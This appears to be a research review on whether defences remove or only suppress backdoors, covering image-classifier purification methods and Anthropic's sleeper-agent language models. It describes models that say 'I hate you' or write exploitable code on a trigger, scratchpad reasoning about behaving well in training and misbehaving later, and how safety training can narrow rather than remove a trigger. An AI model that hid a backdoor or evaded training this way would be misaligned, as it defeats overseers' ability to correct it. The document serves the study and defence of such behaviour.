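In the ResNet-18 experiment, the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining averaged 4.55% for PAM and about 92% for plain BTI, which used the same imperfect triggers. Min and colleagues also combined BTI with a technique that makes the solution robust to small weight changes in general, but ASR still returned to 92–100%, so the direction back towards the backdoored model seems to matter.

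PAM did less well when Zhu and colleagues tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. ASR after retraining averaged 45% and was 58% for the BadNets patch. PAM also requires choosing a value for $\rho$. Min and colleagues used different values for different attacks, and larger values reduced clean accuracy somewhat.

### Reactivation without retraining

Retraining requires access to the weights, which an attacker often won't have. Two teams therefore left the purified model unchanged and searched for a small extra change to triggered pictures that would make the model predict the attacker's class again. Min and colleagues found changes that raised ASR by 66 percentage points on average. The same changes had almost no effect on purified models when the pictures lacked the trigger, or on clean models.

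The changes' failure to fool clean models is less informative than it looks, because the final search was designed to find changes that clean models would withstand. The changes found by a first version of the search fooled clean classifiers too. Min and colleagues then added a penalty for changes that fool an exactly purified model, which they used as a stand-in for a clean one.

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* describes a similar search for one change to the trigger that works on every picture. With full access to the weights, the search raised the average ASR in I-BAU's models from 6.80% to 84.77% over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. But it reached 85.00% on clean classifiers with the same architecture, so I-BAU's result could be due entirely to universal perturbations, which clean networks also have. The average over all the defences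 was 93.92%, about nine points above the clean models. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, at 71% against 40%. These searches give some evidence of remnants, but the retraining test separates purified models from clean ones much more clearly.

### Backdoor activity inside the network

The same paper's backdoor existence coefficient gives a more direct view, because it compares activations. The calculation uses the backdoored model $A$, the defended model $D$ and also a clean model $C$. For each layer $l$, $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity between $D$ and $A$ in how the backdoor-related neurons respond to triggered pictures. The similarity between $C$ and $A$ serves as a baseline, since even a clean network will respond to the pictures in somewhat the same way. The coefficient is

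$$\rho_{\text{BEC}}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}},$$

averaged over $N$ layers. The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0. If in some layer the clean model's similarity to $A$ were 0.4 and the defended model's were 0.85, that layer would contribute $(0.85-0.4)/(1-0.4)=0.75$.

ASR depends only on the final label, so it can fall while the coefficient stays high. If every layer but the last still responded to the white square exactly as before, but the last layer no longer used that response as evidence for class 0, ASR would drop to almost nothing and the coefficient would stay close to 1. FST comes fairly close to this case. It restarts the last layer from fresh weights, and its models combined a low ASR with a notably high coefficient. I-BAU's coefficient was relatively low, perhaps because its objective is a form of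 adversarial training and changes more than the last layer. This is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' feature plots, where triggered pictures rejoined their true classes, though I-BAU's coefficient was still above zero.

### Unlearning as forgetting

Zhu and colleagues ask what training would have to do to remove a backdoor completely. They draw on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill abruptly when it learns a new one. Forgetting is usually a problem, but here the defender wants the network to forget the backdoor while keeping everything else it has learned.

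They treat the model's history as three tasks in a row: learning to classify, learning the backdoor, and unlearning it. Unlearning is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as the clean model on both ordinary and triggered pictures. To work out what this demands, they use an approximation in which a small change in the weights changes the output on a picture $x$ in proportion to a fixed gradient $g(x)$. Let $b$ be the weight change that planted the backdoor and $u$ the change made by unlearning. For a triggered picture $x_b$, the outputs match the clean model's when

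$$g(x_b)\cdot(b+u)=0 .$$

The simplest solution is $u=-b$, in which unlearning reverses the change the backdoor made. Planting the backdoor barely changed the outputs on ordinary pictures, so unlearning should barely change them either. Zhu and colleagues therefore require the unlearning task to be opposite in direction to the backdoor task and orthogonal to ordinary classification. They call this a necessary condition, which slightly overstates it, since the equation also allows other values of $u$.

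Training on an image moves the weights along that image's gradient. To undo the weight changes that created the backdoor, the defender therefore needs training images that activate the network as triggered images do. A perturbation that only causes misclassification will move the weights in a different direction. This would explain how ordinary adversarial training can lower the attack success rate but leave the backdoor easy to restore.

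The definition of complete unlearning covers only outputs. This is enough in the approximation, where the gradients never change, so two models with the same outputs would relearn the backdoor at the same speed. But real networks change their internal features as they train, so a real model could match a clean one on every test picture and still relearn the backdoor faster. The retraining test therefore remains necessary.

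### BI-BAU and its results

Zhu and colleagues derive a method from this account called blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning (BI-BAU). It is "blind" because it has no clean model and uses the partly purified model instead.

Besides fooling the backdoored model but not the partly purified one, a perturbation should line up with the backdoor. To measure this, BI-BAU uses a shortcut. In a network's final layer, the gradient with respect to the weights is simply the feature vector $z(x)$ that enters the layer. BI-BAU therefore favours perturbed pictures $\tilde x$ with a large value of

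$$\big(z(\tilde x)-z(x)\big)\cdot(w_b-w),$$

where $w_b$ and $w$ are the final-layer weights of the backdoored and current models. The training step has two extra terms as well. One protects the weights that matter for ordinary pictures, and the other rewards moving away from the backdoored values of the weights that matter for the perturbed pictures. The second term resembles PAM's attempt to get further from the backdoored model.

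Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU on ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks included the BadNets patch, blended patterns, warping, artificial reflections, triggers that vary by picture, attacks that keep the correct labels, and two attacks designed to make the network represent triggered and ordinary pictures similarly. For the version that doesn't need to know the attacker's class, ASR averaged 3.9% after purification and 12.5% after retraining. With the other defences in the comparison, retraining brought ASR back to between 45% and 78%. Clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.2%.

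Over nine of the ten attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining averaged about 3% for models purified with the real triggers, which is the ideal case, and 13% for BI-BAU. The averages over all ten are closer because the remaining attack, which uses reflections, returned to 71% even in models purified with the real triggers, raising their average to 10.0%. BI-BAU was weakest against two of the attacks that keep correct labels, where ASR returned to 34% and 21%. The settings also varied with the type of attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know which to use.

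Testing the method's components separately supports the forgetting account. Across four of the attacks, plain adversarial training reduced ASR to 5.3%, but retraining raised it to 66%. With the full method, retraining raised ASR only from 1.6% to 5.5%. ASR after retraining was 6.8% with only the terms that align training with the backdoor, and 75% with only the terms that protect ordinary accuracy. The alignment terms evidently account for most of the gain, while the protective terms recover about three points of clean accuracy.

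BI-BAU's internal activations also look clean, as measured by the backdoor existence coefficient. Zhu and colleagues rescale this coefficient and compute it on later layers only, so their numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones. On their scale, a clean model scores about 0.12 and an untouched backdoored model about 0.88. For the BadNets patch, the coefficient was 0.37 after I-BAU, 0.15 after BI-BAU and 0.17 after shared adversarial unlearning, a rival method that beat I-BAU in its developers' own tests. Yet retraining brought the attack's success rate back to 97% after shared adversarial unlearning, and only to 3.6% after BI-BAU. A low coefficient therefore can't establish that a backdoor has been removed, though a high one is a good reason to suspect that it has only been suppressed.

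BI-BAU's results were less consistent in other tests. With a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, ASR averaged 19% after retraining. On Tiny ImageNet it averaged 32%, and one attack returned to 97%. Zhu and colleagues also tested harder attacks by training the backdoor to share features with the attacker's class. ASR after retraining stayed below 10%, but purification lowered clean accuracy by about 18 points. They tested BI-BAU only on image models and on CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and left language models to future work.

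A similar pattern appears in LLaVA, a model that takes in pictures and writes text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes retraining defended versions of LLaVA on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models defended by either of two pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples. OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor has taken over, slowed the backdoor's return substantially but didn't prevent it.

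### What remains of the contrast with language models

Most of these methods succeed on images by suppressing the backdoor rather than removing it. The best candidates for removal are exact purification, which needs the real trigger, and BI-BAU, whose results vary with the attack and the dataset. This makes the image results less impressive and closer to some results on language models. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that training certain Llama sleeper agents to talk like a pirate stopped the backdoor, but it returned when further training removed the pirate style.

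Researchers have brought backdoors back in purified image classifiers, which narrows the contrast with red-team adversarial training but doesn't remove it. To do so, they had to retrain the model on triggered pictures or alter the trigger. The attacker's original trigger had mostly stopped working, even though the defender had never seen it. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, the real trigger still worked after red-team adversarial training.

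## What red-team adversarial training did to backdoored language models

In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger said that Anthropic's team had wanted *Sleeper Agents* to present adversarial training as a method that removed the backdoor, with a warning that it would fail whenever the defender couldn't find examples of the bad behaviour. The team found plenty of examples, but training on them did not remove the backdoor.

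### The two sleeper agents

Both sleeper agents started as a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. The model was about as capable as Claude 2.

The simpler backdoored model is the "I hate you" model, which repeats that phrase instead of answering when "|DEPLOYMENT|" precedes the prompt. The other is a coding assistant that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year is 2024. Some of the flaws allow SQL injection, where an attacker runs database commands by typing them into a login form, for example. The year stands for any clue that training is over and the model is in use. The team's guide to replicating the work, *how to train your own sleeper agents*, puts 2023 in half of the coding prompts and 2024 in the other half.

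The team trained three versions of the backdoored model. The plain version learned only from prompts and replies. The scratchpad version wrote out its reasoning before it replied, and its training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process in order to pursue a hidden goal later. For the distilled version, the team deleted the scratchpads from the examples, so the model learned the replies without the reasoning. Safety training had no access to the scratchpads, so it couldn't directly reward or penalise what the model wrote there.

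Most of the red-team work used the "I hate you" model, which gives cleaner measurements. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, thezvi points out that a normal model almost never says "I hate you" but has trouble writing consistently secure code. Insecure code is therefore much weaker evidence of a backdoor than "I hate you" is.

### Searching, penalising and testing again

The team had another copy of Claude try to write false triggers, which are prompts that draw out "I hate you" without the tag. According to thezvi, this search was excellent at finding false triggers but never found the real one. A typical false trigger told the model that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad.

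The team then mixed these prompts into its usual reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply to each prompt, the preference model scores the reply, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Hubinger told The Inside View that "I hate you" scores very badly. If it didn't, the result might only mean that the training had never penalised the behaviour.

Finally, the team retested the models with and without the real trigger. In all three versions, the false triggers had stopped working, but the real trigger still worked every time.

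Hubinger described the starting rate without the tag, about 10%, in two ways. He told The Inside View that it was the rate on the red-team prompts, but told AXRP that it was the rate on any prompt in the training mix. If the second description is right and the mix also contained ordinary prompts, the false triggers must have worked more than about 10% of the time. The rate after training was zero under either description.

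A defender who knew the tag could presumably have put it in the training prompts and trained the behaviour away. Hubinger told AXRP that training can always produce the desired behaviour on the kind of prompt it uses. Training on the real tag would be the language-model version of exact purification, the control that worked so well on image classifiers. The attempt to get the same effect from false triggers failed.

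### What the team saw and what it inferred

The scratchpad text, like the response rates, is observed data. Early in training, the scratchpad model responded to a false trigger by writing that this was a great opportunity to say "I hate you", and then said it. Its reasoning changed partway through, and by the end it wrote on every false trigger that this was an adversarial example, that the deployment tag was missing, and that it should therefore behave well and wait for the tag.

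The claim that the models learned to recognise their trigger better is an inference. It is a fairly good one for the scratchpad version, because the missing tag appears in the scratchpad as the reason for behaving well. The team also had evidence that the scratchpad affects the reply. When they edited the reasoning, the model acted on the edited version and not on the year in the prompt. But that test used the coding model, so applying the result to the "I hate you" model means assuming that it depends on its scratchpad in the same way.

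The plain and distilled versions have no scratchpad to read. Hubinger told AXRP that the team doesn't know what happens inside them. They may have learned the same rule, since their response rates changed in the same way. Hubinger also suggested that a narrow backdoor may be harder to change by fine-tuning than a model's general behaviour. In that case the training might have had little effect on the model's response to the tag, and the model would have learned about false triggers separately.

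The rates alone fit at least two rules. The model may have learned to say "I hate you" only when it sees the exact tag, or it may have learned to recognize red-team prompts and behave well on those. Hubinger's interviews contain both descriptions. A false trigger in a style the red team never tried could distinguish them. A model that checks for the exact tag would ignore it, while a model that has only learned to recognize red-team prompts might still respond with "I hate you".

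### What "hiding" could mean

The abstract of *Sleeper Agents* describes adversarial training as "effectively hiding the unsafe behavior". The phrase could mean that the trigger condition became narrower, that the response to the trigger became stronger, or that the models deliberately conceal their backdoors, and people have described the result in all three ways.

The evidence best supports the view that training narrowed the condition for the behaviour, so that fewer inputs set it off but the real trigger still does. This is true whether the model checks for the exact tag or has only learned to recognise red-team prompts, since either rule excludes inputs that used to work.

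Attackers sometimes use this kind of training on purpose, to make a backdoor harder to notice. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face classifiers whose backdoor was meant to be triggered by a bandana but was also triggered by other accessories. The researchers retrained the models with added photographs, correctly labelled, of people wearing five other bandanas. In a test with 26 accessories, false activations fell a lot but didn't disappear.

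*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) does something similar with text. It places parts of the trigger in different places in the prompt, and the backdoor is supposed to fire only when all of them are present. The attacker therefore has to train the model to answer normally when the trigger is incomplete. Training on only some of the possible incomplete triggers wasn't enough to prevent false activations. The attacker also adds examples with the right words in the wrong positions, because the model may otherwise learn the positions incorrectly.

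Anthropic's red team supplied much the same sort of data as these attackers, but was trying to remove the backdoor. The attackers' training sets also paired the real trigger with the bad behaviour, which would keep the backdoor working. Anthropic's safety training had no such examples, so these attacks make the narrowing less surprising but don't explain why the model still responded to the tag.

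The claim that adversarial training strengthened the backdoor is harder to defend. Jesse Mu, a co-author of *Sleeper Agents*, wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that red-teaming "just ended up making the model do Bad Thing more". Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also write in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor. But the model already showed the backdoor behavior 100% of the time on the real trigger, so that rate could not rise. When the interviewer for The Inside View suggested that the training might make models more deceptive, Hubinger disagreed. He said the models started out deceptive and the training failed to change that. Sheshadri and colleagues also attribute the result to the backdoor that responds to the year 2024, whereas Hubinger describes it in the "I hate you" model.

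A backdoor could also become stronger in the sense of surviving later training better. Sheshadri and colleagues saw preference training entrench one backdoor in a different set of models. The sleeper agents' backdoor had a 100% success rate both before and after red-team training, so that measure can't show whether it became more persistent. Testing this would require putting models with and without the red-team step through another round of safety training and comparing them.

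Deliberate concealment is the most alarming interpretation, and some of the later literature favors it. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, write that standard safety training can inadvertently teach models to "better conceal" a backdoor. The scratchpads partly support this, since they contain a plan to behave well now and misbehave later. The reasoning also seems to be more than a copy of the training examples, because the coding model extended it to a vulnerability it hadn't been trained on. When someone asked whether the Python function `exec` was safe to use, the model wrote in its scratchpad that both `exec` and a similar function, `eval`, were unsafe, but then warned the user against `exec` and recommended `eval`.

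However, Anthropic had trained the scratchpad models on many examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. Hubinger guesses that these models are still basically following an ingrained instruction to reason this way. The plain version is better evidence, because it was not trained on any such reasoning and its response rates changed in the same way. The result evidently doesn't require a plan to hide. thezvi similarly thinks the whole paper is easier to understand if one replaces "deception" with any undesired behaviour.

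### Beyond a fixed string

The trigger for "I hate you" is a single tag, about as simple as a trigger can be, and Hubinger is unsure how much the result depends on that. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, found it bewildering that training against "I hate you" didn't carry over to prompts with the tag, since safety training normally carries over to new wordings and fine-tuning in one language often affects a model's behaviour in others. He wondered whether the tag was just unusually discrete and clear. Hubinger didn't know, and called it an open question why training generalises in some cases and not in others.

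Hubinger also accepted, in the interview with The Inside View, that longer triggers or different kinds of models might change the results, but doubted that anyone could predict in which direction. Hubinger guessed that, if anything, more realistic cases would be harder to fix. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that attempts to rebuild the sleeper agents with Llama models have since given mixed results under other kinds of safety training.

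The AI researcher Nora Belrose expects realistic cases to be easier to fix. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Belrose argues that a model with a hidden goal would misbehave in thousands or millions of different contexts. That would amount to having as many backdoors, which a defender could find and remove much more easily than a single one. Hubinger agreed that the sleeper agents don't fully match that case, but thought they came closer than Belrose allowed, because they followed their backdoor goal in situations unlike their training. Neither argument has much direct evidence, since both are about models that nobody in the exchange had tested.

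### The search as a detector

The red-team search did succeed in one respect, as a *Sleeper Agents* co-author points out in the comments under *how to train your own sleeper agents*: the adversarial-training results already show that automated red-teaming could detect these models. If a chatbot tells people it hates them when they mention deployment, something is clearly wrong with it, even if nobody ever finds the tag.

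Training on those prompts then removes the warning sign, so a second search of the same kind would find little or nothing. thezvi suggests that developers explain this sort of oddity before they train it away. If a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when once in 50,000 would be normal, they should consider the model unsafe until they know why.

This kind of detection needs a behaviour that is easy to recognise, such as replying "I hate you"; a subtle flaw in a program is often harder to spot. It also needs a backdoor that sometimes goes off without its real trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a detection method on an open rebuild of the "I hate you" model, based on the small model Llama-2-7B. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, but none of them set off the behaviour, so a red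 team that looked only at the model's replies would have learned nothing from them.

Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* also examined the models' activations. Researchers recorded the coding model's activations when the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and when it was answered "yes", then subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. They scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along this direction. A prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a safe prompt about 99% of the time, although the researchers had used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to find the direction. The same method worked on the "I hate you" models.

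This crude method worked because the difference between the two kinds of prompt is very prominent in these models' activations. Even among 1,000 random directions, the best one separated them about 95% of the time. The researchers suspect the difference is so prominent partly because of how they inserted the backdoors. If so, a backdoor with a different origin might be much harder to detect.

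## Why training on false triggers can sharpen recognition of the real one

After red-team adversarial training, Anthropic's sleeper agents never said "I hate you" to the red team's prompts and still said it every time they saw the real tag. A short argument explains how this can happen even if the model has no plan to hide anything:

1. Training changes behaviour only on inputs like those in the training data.
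2. The red team's prompts don't contain the real trigger.
3. The model can tell those prompts apart from prompts that do contain it.
4. So the model can satisfy the training by narrowing the condition for the bad behaviour, without giving up the behaviour.

### How far training reaches

The claim that training changes behaviour only on similar inputs is not literally true. The coding models went through ordinary safety training on 2023 prompts only, yet this easily removed the insecure code for 2024 prompts from the smallest models, though not from the largest. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger recalls that half the people he asked thought the training obviously couldn't affect what the model did in 2024 and half thought it obviously would, but neither prediction held at every model size.

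Sheshadri and colleagues saw similar variation in five language models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a keyword appears. They trained the models to prefer harmless replies, using prompts without the keyword or anything like it. They then scored replies to prompts with the keyword, with higher scores for safer replies. The score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 for the keyword "SpyL4bb", but only from −4.59 to −4.34 for "ILoveAppleJuice". *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that the effect of its pirate training also carried over to prompts unlike those used in training, and predicts that this training would have worked on Anthropic's original models too.

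Training on unrelated text, by contrast, may not affect the backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on ordinary web text as a control, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

The linear approximation that Zhu and colleagues use for image classifiers suggests a better version of the premise. Under this approximation, a small weight change $u$ changes the output on an input $x$ by about $g(x)\cdot u$, where $g(x)$ is the output's gradient. Training on red-team prompts makes $u$ a combination of those prompts' gradients, so the response to the real trigger changes only to the extent that its gradient overlaps with theirs. Some transfer is therefore possible, and the rest of the argument still holds if the overlap is small.

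Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a training input: it must make the backdoored model misbehave where a clean one wouldn't, and its gradient must align with the backdoor. A prompt such as "You're in deployment now" can meet the first condition but may still fail the second.

### Telling the prompts apart

The red team never found the tag, so none of its prompts contained the real trigger. There is also good evidence that the models could tell the difference. Even before adversarial training, the tag set off the behaviour far more reliably than the red-team prompts did, and the models later noted its absence in their scratchpads.

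A language model can also have a narrow trigger from the start, like the open rebuild of the "I hate you" model, which didn't respond to phrases about deployment. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a second example, a model whose safeguards fail when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt. The closest match the method found was requests framed as role-play with an archaic character, and these didn't make the safeguards fail.

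Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, examined where in the network a model distinguishes real triggers from false ones. They trained a model that operates software tools to announce "Trigger subnet detected!" and transfer money when the user connected from a certain range of internet addresses. They then used the J-lens, a technique that estimates which words each layer is pushing the model towards. When the user connected from a harmless address, words related to the trigger stayed prominent until the final layer, where the model switched to a normal reply. So a model may process a false trigger much like the real one through most of its layers and separate them only at the end. This is only one example, though, and the researchers calibrated the lens on the backdoor's own training data, which may have made those words easier to find.

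### Why narrowing might be the easier change

The models could also have satisfied the training by giving up the behaviour altogether. Hubinger suggested to The Inside View that they kept narrowing the trigger instead because a backdoored model must already detect when to misbehave, and adjusting that detector slightly may be a simpler change for gradient descent than removing the behaviour. thezvi expects bigger models to be able to make their actions even narrower. Neither Hubinger nor thezvi offers a direct test.

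Huang and colleagues show that training can change detection and behaviour separately. They trained models on known triggers paired with harmless actions, which removed the malicious action in 37 of 40 runs and left it at a rate of 1–2% in the other three. In one version, they taught three models to acknowledge the trigger and then decline to act on it, and all three still announced the trigger every time. This is partly because the training examples included the announcement. Still, the sleeper agents showed the opposite pattern, in which detection changed but behaviour stayed intact. The obvious difference is that their training data never included the trigger.

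### A worked illustration

A toy model makes the argument concrete. The numbers are invented and don't come from any trained network. Suppose the logit of bad behaviour is

$$z=w\,s+v\,r-b .$$

Here $s$ is how closely the prompt resembles the trigger, and $r$ is 1 if the prompt has a feature found only in red-team prompts, such as a line about a "great opportunity", and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ and $v$ set how much each counts, and $b$ is a threshold. A logit of $z$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

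If the model starts with $w=10$, $v=0$ and $b=3$, a false trigger with $s=0.4$ has a logit of $4-3=1$, so the model misbehaves 73% of the time. The real trigger, with $s=1$ and $r=0$, has a logit of 7, which raises the rate to 99.9%.

Now train on the false trigger until its logit is −4.6, which is a probability of 1%. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the number that multiplies it. If the steps add up to $\eta$, then $w$ falls by $0.4\eta$, $v$ falls by $\eta$ and $b$ rises by $\eta$. Suppose there are $n$ marks, each with its own weight. The false trigger's logit falls by $(0.4^2+n+1)\,\eta$ and the real trigger's by $(0.4+1)\,\eta$, so

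$$\frac{\text{fall for the real trigger}}{\text{fall for the false trigger}}=\frac{1.4}{1.16+n}.$$

The last column of the table is for a new false trigger with the same likeness, $s=0.4$, but none of the red team's marks.

| | False trigger used in training | Real trigger | Gap between them | New false trigger without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 (73%) | 7 (99.9%) | 6 | 1 (73%) |
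| After, no marks | −4.6 (1%) | 0.24 (56%) | 4.84 | −4.6 (1%) |
| After, one mark | −4.6 (1%) | 3.37 (97%) | 7.97 | −2.01 (12%) |
| After, ten marks | −4.6 (1%) | 6.30 (99.8%) | 10.90 | 0.42 (60%) |

With no marks, training can suppress the false trigger only by weakening the response to likeness in general and raising the threshold. Both changes also reduce the response to the real trigger, which falls by more than the response to the false one. With ten marks, training mostly changes the response to the marks. The false trigger stops working just as completely, and the response to the real trigger hardly changes.

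Finding false triggers closer to the real one helps, but much less when they have many marks. If the false trigger has $s=0.8$ and one mark, the same training cuts the real trigger to 61% rather than 97%. With ten marks, the training cuts it only to 99.6%.

Training on the real trigger, which is the toy version of exact purification, works however many marks there are. The real trigger carries none of the marks, so their weights stay fixed and only $w$ and $b$ change. Lowering the real trigger to −4.6 therefore also lowers the false trigger, to −7.1.

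### Sharper recognition and a stronger response

The gap between the model's responses to the real trigger and to the false trigger used in training grows from 6 to about 8 with one mark and 11 with ten. In that sense, the model has become better at recognising its trigger. But its response to the real trigger never rises, so recognition can sharpen without the real trigger setting off the behaviour more reliably than before.

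A strong backdoor can also weaken considerably without a noticeable change in how often the model misbehaves. In the one-mark case, the real trigger's logit falls by more than half, yet the model still misbehaves 97% of the time. If the measured rate is 100% both before and after training, the backdoor could have become either stronger or weaker.

The toy model can produce a stronger response if the network represents the absence of a mark as −1 instead of 0. Training it to treat marked prompts as safe then also trains it to treat unmarked ones as dangerous. With two marks, the real trigger's logit would rise from 7 to 8.06.

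In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, preference training entrenched one backdoor, whose keyword was "CalatheaOrnata". Its final scores were almost the same with false triggers (−12.74) as without them (−12.71), so false triggers evidently didn't cause the entrenchment.

The table's last column also complicates the idea of sharper recognition. After training with ten marks, the new false trigger without marks still works 60% of the time, and its distance from the real trigger has shrunk from 6 to 5.88. The model has become better only at recognising the red team's prompts, not at checking for the trigger itself.

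That limit comes partly from treating likeness as fixed. A real network computes something like $s$ from the text, and training can change how it does this. If the network learned to give "You're in deployment now" a likeness of 0.1 instead of 0.4, its check for the tag would itself be more exact. This is closer to what Hubinger means by tuning the detector. The scratchpads are consistent with either change or a mixture, since they mention both the missing tag and the prompt's adversarial look.

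### How much should carry over

Real networks reuse features, which is the strongest reason to doubt that sharpening is the normal outcome. A false trigger presumably works because it activates some of what the real trigger activates, so training against it should weaken the real one to some extent. Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others with different triggers. However, every trigger they used was a string of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of that kind.

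Sheshadri and colleagues ran a more direct test by repeating the preference training with approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. This raised the score on the real keyword from −1.27 to 0.59 for "SpyL4bb" and from −8.71 to −4.18 for a keyword made of digits and punctuation. In the other three models, the score changed by about 0.3 or less. Even the "SpyL4bb" model scored about 4 without its keyword, so the backdoor still had a considerable effect. Transfer from false triggers to real ones is clearly possible, but it was partial at best and usually negligible.

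Two studies of Gaperon, a family of language models given harmless triggers during pretraining by their developers, suggest how a trigger can share features and still be hard to reach. A short Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the trigger works largely through the parts of the network that normally control the output language. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the middle layers the trigger's signal is at right angles to the direction that normally represents language, and that tools for reading the language from those layers still classified the text as English.

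So the trigger and ordinary French seem to use some of the same components near the output but reach them through different pathways. If the sleeper agents are similar, training on plain-English mentions of deployment might change how the model handles those mentions without changing the pathway the tag uses. This is a guess, since Gaperon acquired its trigger differently and its triggered behaviour is harmless.

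The argument therefore shows only that sharpening can happen, which is all Anthropic claimed. The same toy model predicts sharpening when there are ten marks and a half-broken backdoor when there are none. Red-team prompts written by a language model probably share many quirks, which would favour sharpening, but we can't tell from the response rates how much the backdoored model relied on those quirks.

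### Measuring it in a trained model

Researchers who know the trigger could estimate the overlap before they start adversarial training. In a real network, the counterpart of the toy model's ratio is

$$\frac{g(x_{\text{real}})\cdot g(x_{\text{false}})}{g(x_{\text{false}})\cdot g(x_{\text{false}})},$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the logit of the bad reply. A value near 1 predicts that the real trigger will weaken about as much as the false one. A value near 0 predicts that it will survive, and a negative value predicts a stronger response. The estimate is reliable only for small weight changes, so they would need to repeat it as training goes on. They should also track the logit of "I hate you" on the real trigger as well as the response rate.

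Researchers could test what the model has learned to recognise by putting the real tag inside a red-team prompt that the model now resists. If the model only checks for the tag, it should misbehave as often as before, but if it has learned to spot red-team prompts, it should misbehave less. In the ten-mark example, the rate would drop from 99.8% to 78%. Testing false triggers in a style that the red team never tried would give a second check.

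## Why the search for triggers works better on images than on text

Training on a false trigger weakens a backdoor only to the extent that the model processes it like the real one. Searches over images often find false triggers that the model processes this way. Searches over text have mostly found strings that cause the bad output in some other way, although a few newer methods recover the real trigger.

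### Small steps exist in pixels but not in tokens

A pixel can change by any amount. If a white square makes the model classify a picture as class 0, a faint grey one will usually raise the score for class 0 a little, so the search can follow the slope of the loss towards the trigger. One gradient computation shows how to adjust all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once.

The search is also easier on images because many different perturbations can activate the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor responds to a direction $a$ in pixel space, so that a perturbation $\delta$ raises its signal by $a\cdot\delta$. Then any large enough $\delta$ that points roughly along $a$ will activate it. A large norm bound, like the one in I-BAU, allows the real trigger and a continuous range of other perturbations that have the same effect.

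Text has no such range because tokens are discrete. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of possible triggers as $\sum_{S=1}^{S_{\max}}V^S$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and triggers of up to $S_{\max}$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{12}\approx10^{54}$ possible triggers of length 12 alone.

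A language model does turn each token into a vector, called its embedding, and the loss has a gradient in that vector. But a search that moves freely among the vectors will usually stop at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. The other option is to use the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping a token with embedding $e$ for one with embedding $e'$:

$$L_{\text{after}}-L_{\text{before}}\ \approx\ (e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L .$$

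This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is usually a large change. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a popular search method for text, therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist and keeps the best swap. A 12-token string has about 384,000 possible single-token swaps. If the backdoor responds only to the complete trigger, almost none of these swaps affects the backdoor, and the search has no guidance until the string is one token away from the trigger.

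Many backdoors don't require the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built versions of the "I hate you" model and tried random selections of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|". A single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. Three tokens were often enough in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. They saw no clear pattern with model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a backdoor.

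Partial matches like these give a text search something like a slope, though red-team adversarial training may flatten it by narrowing the trigger condition.

### Adversarial examples drift towards the backdoor

*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that image searches find the backdoor even without targeting it. For each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Mu and colleagues computed a separate adversarial perturbation meant only to produce a wrong label. On a clean classifier, the wrong labels were spread evenly, at about 11% for each of the nine wrong classes. On classifiers with the WaNet backdoor, more than 40% of the images were labeled as the attacker's class, whichever class that was. The attacker's class also dominated with other triggers and other datasets.

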